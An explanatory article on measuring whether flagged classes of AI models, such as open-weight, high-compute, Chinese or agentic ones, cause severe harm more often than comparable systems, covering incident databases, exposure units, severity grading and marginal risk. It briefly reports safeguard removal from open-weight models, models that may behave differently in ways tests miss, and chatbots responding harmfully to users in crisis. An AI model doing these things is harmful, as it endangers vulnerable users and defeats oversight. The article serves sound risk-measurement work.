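# Do flagged classes of AI models cause severe harm more often than comparable models?

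## What is being compared, and why are incident counts not enough?

Governments, security agencies and researchers single out some classes of AI system as more dangerous than others. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computation to train. In the United States, the chairmen of two House committees want Chinese models out of federal systems. Other warnings concern models that anyone can download, or AI systems that act with little supervision. The question is whether the systems in each class cause severe harm more often than comparable systems outside it. Incident counts cannot answer this, because they rise with use and publicity as well as with danger.

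### Rates, ratios and differences

A *flagged class* is a group of AI systems that a law, an agency or researchers have singled out as possibly more dangerous. It is compared with a *reference group*, which may be other AI systems or people doing the same work without AI. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. A *severe harm* is harm above a stated threshold, such as a death, a serious injury, a large financial loss or a major security breach.

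The number of severe incidents depends on the threshold chosen for severity. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a "serious incident" to include deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but also breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A count using that definition could put an unlawful hiring decision in the same category as a death.

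*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, in a stated unit such as miles, conversations or tool calls (single actions that an AI system takes through other software). Dividing the number of severe harms by the exposure gives the *base rate*. Write b₁ for the base rate of the flagged class and b₀ for that of the reference group. Two comparisons are then possible:

rate ratio = b₁ / b₀

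rate difference = b₁ − b₀

The ratio of two harm rates and the difference between them can give very different impressions. Suppose a flagged class causes 3 deaths per billion sessions and its reference group causes 1. The ratio is 3, which sounds alarming, but the difference of 2 deaths per billion sessions adds 2 in a million to the yearly risk of death for someone who opens a thousand sessions a year. If another flagged class causes 1,200 severe harms per million sessions and its reference group causes 1,000, the ratio is only 1.2, yet ten million sessions bring 2,000 extra harms. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the flagged feature is associated with severe harm, and the difference for estimating how much harm there is to prevent. Neither measures how bad the harms are once they count as severe, so a class could cause severe harm less often than its reference group and still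 be more dangerous if its rare harms were enormous.

The unit of exposure matters as much as the threshold. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that "the denominator defines the question". Suppose, hypothetically, that AI agents (systems that take actions through tools, with some autonomy) cause 10 severe harms per million sessions and chatbots cause 2. The agents' rate per session is five times the chatbots' rate. But if an agent completes twenty tasks in a session and a chatbot completes one, agents cause 0.5 harms per million tasks and chatbots still cause 2, so the agents' rate per task is a quarter of the chatbots' rate. A company deciding whether to give an agent a fixed amount of work wants the rate per task, while a regulator looking at how people use the products today may well want the rate per session.

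### From harms to reports

Nobody observes a base rate directly. An analyst has reports: entries in a public incident database, filings with a regulator, news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of these runs three things together, namely how much people use the systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to come to notice. As an equation:

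reported count = exposure × base rate × reporting probability

The first two terms multiply to the number of harms that occurred. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a harm appears in the data. The equation gives the average count, and actual counts will vary around it by chance, by a large proportion when they are small. The equation also assumes one report per harm, which is often false. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news reports, for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

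Their main example shows that incident counts can rise while the rate of harm falls. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news. They then estimated that exposure, defined as conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, grew from about 4 million to about 12 million. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

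That estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and bases the fall in the rate on newer models' better scores on OpenAI's own set of difficult conversations. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the rate fell at 59%. They counted bad responses, which may or may not have hurt anyone, so the example is only weak evidence about severe harm. But it does show that entries can rise sixfold while a product becomes safer per use.

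Comparing two classes works the same way. Divide each group's reported count by its exposure, and what remains is the base rate times the reporting probability. With p₁ and p₀ for the reporting probabilities in the flagged class and the reference group, the observed rate ratio is

(b₁ × p₁) / (b₀ × p₀) = true rate ratio × (p₁ / p₀)

Exposure has dropped out, provided the analyst measured it correctly. Reporting has not. Here is a hypothetical case:

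| | Flagged class | Reference group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 30 | 40 |
| Sessions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reports per million sessions | 3 | 1 |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 10% |
| Harms that occurred | 100 | 400 |
| Harms per million sessions | 10 | 10 |

The flagged class looks slightly safer by raw counts, with 30 reports against 40, but three times as dangerous by reports per session. The two groups are actually equally dangerous, and the observed ratio arises only because people report harms in the flagged class three times as often. If the reporting probabilities were swapped, so that people reported 10% of harms in the flagged class and 30% in the reference group, the same 70 reports would imply a true ratio of 9. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about who reports what, and reporting laws supply only some of it.

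There are good reasons to expect p₁ and p₀ to differ. Mengesha and colleagues mostly compare one period with the next, and they argue that a steady bias cancels out when you do that. Between two classes, it cancels only if it is equally strong in both. A flag makes that less likely, since journalists and regulators presumably look harder at systems they already worry about. Harms from downloadable models may instead be under-recorded, because a model running on a private machine leaves its developer no logs to search. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records over-represent acute, legally visible and alarming events, and that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce anything to report. A class that typically causes sudden breaches will therefore look worse than one whose typical harm builds up over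 months, even if both cause harm at the same rate.

Errors in measuring exposure distort the ratio just as reporting does. If an analyst finds only half of the flagged class's sessions, the class's observed rate doubles. Good exposure figures exist for some classes, but for others analysts rely on very indirect measures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses official records of miles driven for autonomous vehicles, but it estimates deepfake use from the number of "stars" programmers have given deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

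### Why authorities flag a class

The reasons for flagging vary a good deal, and few of them are records of harm.

Training compute is the most exact criterion. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models "with systemic risk". In the Act's preamble, *Recital 111* treats compute as an approximation of capability, and *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks grow with capability and reach. The Act therefore uses compute as an indirect measure of risk. *Recital 112* notes that developers plan their computing in advance and can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A model can thus enter the flagged class before it has any users, when its exposure is zero and it has no base rate.

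The Act has a separate "high-risk" category based on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *High-risk use cases in certain sensitive areas* describes eight areas in which AI systems "could pose" significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The list in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Mistakes in these fields are harmful whoever makes them, so the natural reference group may be the human officials or recruiters who would otherwise decide.

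Agents draw warnings because of their autonomy. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued guidance on agents with partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They were concerned that the "autonomy and interconnectedness" of agents bring new security risks, such as an agent gaining access rights that nobody meant it to have.

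Released weights and country of origin are often flagged together. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, others can download, run and alter. Users can reach a *closed model* only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen worry that American companies will come to depend on these models, that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, and that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove a capable model's safeguards. They also cite an actual attack. According to public reports, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to break into several of South Korea's largest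 banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

That attack is evidence that such harm can happen, but it adds only one incident to the count for one group of models. Comparing rates would also require a count of attacks that used closed models and a measure of how much each group is used. The committees themselves found that much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

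Official testing of individual models has a similar limit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks. These findings show what the model can do and which requests it will fulfill, but not how often it has harmed anyone. A flag based on feared capability is therefore not evidence of past harm.

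Such a flag may still be sensible. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and there can be good reason to worry about a harm that has never occurred. A clean record doesn't show that the worry was unfounded, particularly if the flag led to controls that limited the harm.

### One system, many classes

How often we should expect a system to cause severe harm depends on which class we use for the estimate. Consider an agent that writes and runs code and is built on an open-weight model. Suppose that AI systems in general cause 2 severe harms per million sessions, agents 8, open-weight models 2 and coding tools 1. The system belongs to all of these classes, so we would expect four times the average rate of harm if we classed it as an agent, the average rate if we classed it as an open-weight model, and half the average rate if we classed it as a coding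 tool.

Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. According to Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), it arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event in question has a different frequency in each. They give the example of a rodeo attended by a thousand people, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. A narrower class would fit his case better but contain less data, and Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo.

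Relying on expert judgement does not avoid this problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects accounts of probability not based on counted frequencies, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who estimates the danger of a coding agent by intuition still has to decide which other systems it resembles.

Some real products fall into more than one class. Cursor is a coding platform from the American company Anysphere. Its flagship model is proprietary, but Anysphere built it on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Its harms would count as American if we classify by product and Chinese if we classify by base model. A model can also change class depending on its setting. The newsletter EHO Musings, in *Open vs. Closed Weights*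 (2026), quotes an OpenAI finding that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" inside the production version of ChatGPT, with its standard instructions and controls. Realised harm (harm that a real party suffered) may not fall by the same factor, but a base rate for the model that ignores its setting could still be far too high or far too low.

Comparing whole classes removes part of the difficulty because it doesn't require a probability for any one system, but the classes still overlap. If people run open-weight models as agents more often than closed models, harms from agents will raise the open-weight rate even if releasing the weights adds no danger. Separating the two effects requires matching, which means comparing only systems or uses that are alike in the other respects that affect harm.

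Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in large numbers. When two estimates disagree over many cases, those cases form their own class, and the outcomes there can refute at least one of the estimates. For example, one analyst might use the agent rate and expect 8 harms per million sessions from open-weight coding agents, while another uses the open-weight rate and expects 2. Over ten million sessions, the first expects 80 harms and the second 20, so if every harm were reported, the count would show that at least one of them was wrong. Over 50,000 sessions, they expect 0.4 and 0.1 harms, so both would predict that the most likely count is zero.

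## How are severe harms and use counted?

A base rate depends on how severe harms and use are counted. Analysts mostly count harms by the rules of a few public incident databases. To measure use, they usually have to choose a unit themselves and rely on whatever figures companies publish.

### Who collects the incidents

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to send in news articles and other documents about harms they have come across. When Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The count therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

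In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors deciding whether a submission describes a new incident to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. A system counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The threshold for harm is low enough to include an unjustified account suspension, so anyone interested in severe harm has to grade the entries afterwards.

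The OECD's monitor relies on software at almost every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into clusters, each about one event. Language models sort the clusters that concern AI into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. They then sort the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the majority label, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model uses three of the articles to write a summary and assign a severity. The monitor is by far the larger collection, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted.

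The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. Other collections are narrower, such as the Agent Incident Registry for AI agents. All of them miss harms that nobody made public, and comparing a database with mandatory reports is one way to find out how many.

### Grading severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, using five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". One incident can cause several types of harm, so adding up the totals for each type counts some incidents more than once. The same level may not represent equal severity across different types of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which describes an early version of the tracker, says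 the levels are meant only as a relative measure within each type.

The word "severe" also means different things on different scales. On a closely related scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, 1 to 99 deaths count as "Substantial", the third level of five, and "Severe" begins with mass casualties. On an older scale that the AI Incident Database hosts, "Severe" covers events in which a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, or nearly did. Filtering for "Severe" would therefore exclude a fatal car crash on the MIT FutureTech scale but include it on the older one, and might also include a near miss there.

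Even on a single scale, raters often disagree. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded 10 incidents on 10 types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The reviewers' score was 0.31, so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce.

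The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. Several language models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeding that level by the most. That is a low standard, and the comparison somewhat favors the models, because a consensus should contain fewer errors than one person's ratings and so be easier to agree with. Haiku 4.5 was also the least consistent model when rating the same incident three times, with an average consistency of 69% across all the classifications in the study.

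Mylius estimated from spot checks that the early tracker's severity rating for about 20% of incidents may have been one or two levels away from a human's. An error of one level can change whether an incident near the threshold counts as severe. Random errors make a comparison between two classes less precise, but errors that mostly run in one direction for one class would bias it. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings, and so had the rating model grade severity from only a list of the reported harms. This precaution is particularly useful for a flagged class, because journalists may well describe its incidents in more alarming terms.

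### What counts as one harm

The databases include events in which nobody came to harm. Including hazards raises the OECD monitor's total by 58%. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a victim who is about to send money to a voice-cloning scammer when a bank employee steps in. If a safeguard built into the voice-cloning service had stopped the scam instead, it would normally not count as a near harm. A class of systems with weak built-in safeguards will therefore collect near harms that a better protected class does not, even if nobody loses money to either. Near harms are useful information about safeguards, but they should not be included in a count of realised harm.

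Counts of harm also depend on whether they count events or victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, although each family could arguably have had its own.

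Chatbots raise the same difficulty, since one flaw can affect thousands of users in much the same way. The database's editors can record a repeat of a known failure as a "variant" of the original incident, whereas car crashes often get separate entries even when they involve the same model of car. Counting entries will therefore make cars look worse than counting victims would. A count of entries can also overstate harm, because Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a notable episode within it, so the episode can count twice.

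Duplicates inflate the OECD monitor's counts in particular. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a new event. A death can produce one entry when it happens and another when the family sues, while the AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to the existing incident. In the OECD search on chatbots and self-harm, entries rose nearly tenfold from 2024 to 2025, from 8 to 77, while the individual cases they covered rose from one to three.

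A count of the general articles among the surplus entries measures media interest. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data this way, tracking the share of coverage that each theme receives. A theme's share can fall while its harms increase if journalists write more about other topics.

### Units of use

User counts are the easiest figures to find because companies often announce them. But one user may ask a chatbot a question once a week, while another may work with an agent every day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it. Such a product could cause far more harm per user than a chatbot used occasionally, but less harm per hour of use.

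The choice between counting users and counting messages also matters within a single product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, even though that figure includes implicit signs.

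Counting conversations, or sessions for agents, comes closer to measuring the amount of use but ignores how long each one is. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 52.4 tool calls per session for Claude Code and 22.2 for another agent, OpenClaw. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, the average session has 92.3 tool calls, but the median is only 23. The longest 1% of sessions have about 1,262 or more calls each and account for at least 13% of all calls. *TraceLab* (2026), a paper on the same project, reports about 11 calls per user request.

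Counting messages would not solve this, because many of an agent's incoming messages come from software. In the sessions *TraceDance* covers, people wrote about three-quarters of the inputs to Claude Code but less than a third of the inputs to OpenClaw. Most of OpenClaw's other inputs were automatic, such as scheduled prompts to check for new work.

Tool calls make sense as a unit of use if each one carries its own chance of going wrong, but most could hardly cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model classified only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The calls came from agents that customers had built on Claude. If all severe harm came from irreversible actions, the rate per irreversible action would be 125 times the rate per tool call. An agent that reads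 two hundred files before changing one adds many calls but little danger, so its rate per call looks reassuringly low.

A tool call also doesn't show what the agent was doing overall. Anthropic cannot reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, so a series of steps that are harmless one by one but harmful together would be hard to spot. The researchers also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe many apparent data thefts were tests. Such tests count toward the exposure even though they put no one at risk.

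Deployments are the places or organisations where a system is in use. Counting them doesn't show how much each one uses the system. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that police used facial recognition in about 25% of US jurisdictions in 2023 and 27% in 2024, but they also cite a report that police searches with one commercial product doubled over the same period. Wrongful arrests per jurisdiction could therefore rise sharply even if each search were no more likely to lead to one.

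For open-weight models, the number of downloads is often the only public figure. Someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it to serve millions of people. Harms per download is therefore a poor estimate of harms per use, and it could be too high or too low. Internet scans can find some self-hosted models, but only those reachable from the internet.

Because sessions differ so much in length, switching from sessions to tool calls can reverse a comparison, just as switching to tasks can. Let n₁ and n₀ be the average number of tool calls per session in the flagged class and the reference group. Then

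rate ratio per call = rate ratio per session × (n₀ / n₁)

An agent can cause more severe harms per session than another agent but fewer per call if it makes more calls per session. For example, *TraceDance* gives averages of 52.4 calls for the flagged agent and 22.2 for the other. If, hypothetically, these agents caused 10 and 6 severe harms per million sessions, the flagged agent's rate would be 1.67 times the other's per session but only 0.71 times per call (0.19 versus 0.27 per million calls). The order would reverse for any per-session ratio between 1 and 2.36, which is the ratio of their average calls. An agent averaging 92.3 calls could cause harm in 90 times as many sessions as a system that takes one action per session and still have the lower rate per action.

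Researchers should measure use in a unit as close as possible to an opportunity for the harm they are studying. For agents that destroy company data, a good unit might be sessions in which the agent has permission to delete that data. Companies rarely publish counts this specific.

### A framework for estimating both numbers

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for making these choices openly. It begins with a monitoring question in four parts, which they abbreviate to SORT:

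- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period, such as a calendar year

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure. For example, an analyst might ask how many companies that let an agent change their live systems suffer a major breach each year. The framework compares one period with the next, but the same kind of question would work for comparing two classes of system if the analyst used the same risk event and unit for both.

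The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

1. Read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain.

An analyst should abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as 1,000 to 200,000. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result, so confidence stays low if exposure is a guess, even when the harm data are excellent.

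In one of their own cases, Mengesha and colleagues could not tell from public evidence whether the rate of data breaches from AI-enabled attacks at large financial organisations had gone up or down. Authorities often flag open-weight models and agents for this kind of harm. In yearly data from the telecommunications company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the fall could easily be noise. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include failed and undetected attacks, which attackers don't report.

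Where an estimate is possible, the analyst gives it an *uncertainty factor*, u. The true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. With u = 2, an estimate of 4 million gives a range of 2 million to 8 million. (Formally, the value follows a log-normal distribution, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of ln u / 1.96.) A computer draws many sets of values from these distributions and records how often exposure and the rate of harm each rise or fall. The trend is "escalating" if both rise and "mitigating" if exposure rises while the rate falls. There is no formula for choosing u, so the analyst has to use judgement.

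### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main example is an estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to US users who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No source counts these conversations directly, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% were American, then scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week. That estimate grew from about 34 million to 243 million. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% and added up the months. Because that figure is a share of weekly users, a "conversation" here means one person in one week, however many times that person turned to the chatbot.

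The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI's tests had marked as undesired. The share used was 60% up to July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October, as newer versions of ChatGPT's default model came into use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
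| Undesired share | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms assessed from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The number of undesired responses rose by two-thirds, but the rate fell to 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.56 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of 2 for the harm estimates and 1.5 for exposure. With those factors, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.18 to 1.73, so the rate may have risen. The probability that use rose while the rate fell is about 82%. Their published figure is lower, at 59%, because they deliberately reduce probabilities when the direction of a trend is uncertain.

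These ranges may not capture the main source of doubt. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the undesired share, month by month. Dividing one by the other gives

rate = Σ(conversations × undesired share) / Σ(conversations)

which is just an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how much use fell in each month. If the number of users were wrong by a factor of ten throughout, the rate would not change. It rests almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

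OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

The direction of the change is better supported. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use as it introduced an updated GPT-5 and other safeguards, which is close to the 60% reduction implied by the drop from 20% to 8%. The longer-term improvement is less certain. The drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a reduction of only 52%.

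Extending these figures beyond ChatGPT required further assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots show signs of suicidal planning as often as ChatGPT's users do.
- Other chatbots give undesired responses at the same rate, and improved at the same times.
- Shares of web traffic reflect shares of users, and other products have the same proportion of Americans.
- Conversations with teenagers carry the same risk as conversations with adults.

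The last assumption is especially doubtful. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and teenagers are drawn to companion products, such as Character.AI, that tend to agree with their users. Errors of this sort also mattered more over the period, as ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

OpenAI labels a response "undesired" if it does not fully meet the company's guidelines, whether or not anyone is injured. The label could apply to a sympathetic reply that fails to mention a crisis line. Someone may also attempt suicide after a response that met every guideline.

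The incident database should be closer to realised harm, but its numbers for this question are strange. The assessed harm rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many harms each described. Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three summarised a wider problem.

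Two of the summaries produced nearly all of the increase. One covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The program counted these users as harms, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT harmed them all. They belong in the exposure count because they had talked to ChatGPT while in distress.

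The database's current rules would probably exclude some of these entries. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out failures that occur only in testing, as well as aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events, unless there is a particular reason to include them. Mengesha and colleagues also require their program to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches. There are only two entries for 2024, so the database alone could not have supported a trend.

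Counting only the individual cases gives 2 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, or 0.5 per million estimated conversations in both years. The OECD monitor's one case in 2024 and three in 2025 also give a constant rate, 0.25 per million. So the reported cases show no fall in harm per conversation, even though the estimated share of undesired responses nearly halved. With so few cases, chance could account for the difference between these trends, and if journalists were quicker to report such cases in 2025, a real fall would not have shown up.

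## Which reference group is fair, and how is it matched?

Whether a rate of severe harm is high depends on what we compare it with. If open-weight models caused 5 severe harms per million sessions, that rate might be high compared with closed models and low compared with people doing the same work by hand. Both comparisons could be correct, because the first is between two kinds of model and the second is between using a model and working without one.

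| Reference group | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| All other models | Does this class cause harm more often than the rest, for whatever reason? |
| Closed models of equal capability | Does releasing the weights lead to more harm? |
| The same model without the flagged feature | How much does the feature change the harm this model causes? |
| People doing the same task | Is it safer to give the work to the AI system or to a person? |
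| The world without the model | How much harm does the model add overall? |

Comparing a flagged class with all other models is easiest, and sometimes it is enough. An insurer setting premiums, for example, mostly needs to know which systems lead to claims, whatever the reason. But a legislator considering restrictions on open weights needs to know whether releasing the weights itself causes the extra harm, so the reference group should be closed models that are similar to the open ones in other respects, especially capability.

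Comparing a model with itself is fairly easy for agents, since a company can switch the tools off. It is harder for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded the weights there is no unreleased version to study. The nearest substitute is probably to compare two ways of running the same weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that users run themselves, on their own hardware or rented machines, from models that a hosting company runs for them, and notes that outsiders can monitor local use poorly or not at all. But the weights are public in both groups, so this comparison estimates the effect of private use, not of release.

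When an AI system is compared with people, the people's error rate may be unknown. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, point out that organisations often treat a long-standing process as safe by convention, without complete records of its results. For cases where the correct answers are unavailable, the paper proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace. The AI system and the people must also handle similar cases. If an AI system handles routine insurance claims and passes the difficult ones to staff, the staff will probably make more serious mistakes per claim even if they are better at the job.

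### Marginal risk

Much of the debate about open-weight models concerns *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the additional risk to society from open models relative to closed models, older technology or some other reference point. An open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk, for example, if the same information is on Wikipedia. Their framework has six steps:

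1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that the disagreement about open models came partly from researchers answering different parts of the question. They acknowledged that the framework covers only known threats and doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release.

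A rate ratio can be misleading about marginal risk, which is the harm a class of models adds to the total. Suppose open and closed models each cause 50 severe harms in 10 million sessions. Attackers responsible for 40 of the closed models' harms then move to open models to escape monitoring, and cause just as many harms there. The open models' rate is now nine times the closed models' rate (90 harms against 10), but the total is still 100. Conversely, an open model that causes harm as often as its closed rivals has a ratio of 1, yet it adds harm if it brings in millions of sessions that would not otherwise have taken place.

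NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, soon adopted the idea in a 2024 report on open weights. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or technology other than AI, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

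Developers use the approach too. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes using marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most testing, and models well behind them would get much less. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, but the framework concedes that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against a baseline.

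Most criticism of marginal risk concerns the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If each of twenty releases raised the risk by a hypothetical 5% over the one before, the total risk would end up at 2.65 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a post-AI baseline especially bad policy for open weights, since nobody can withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high.

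*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could show this. Relaxing safeguards against misuse would be harmless only if attackers already knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if more people use it, whatever its competitors do.

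Other industries also use relative baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB permits no increase, it rules out the gradual increase described above, which a rule that tolerates a "small" addition each time would allow.

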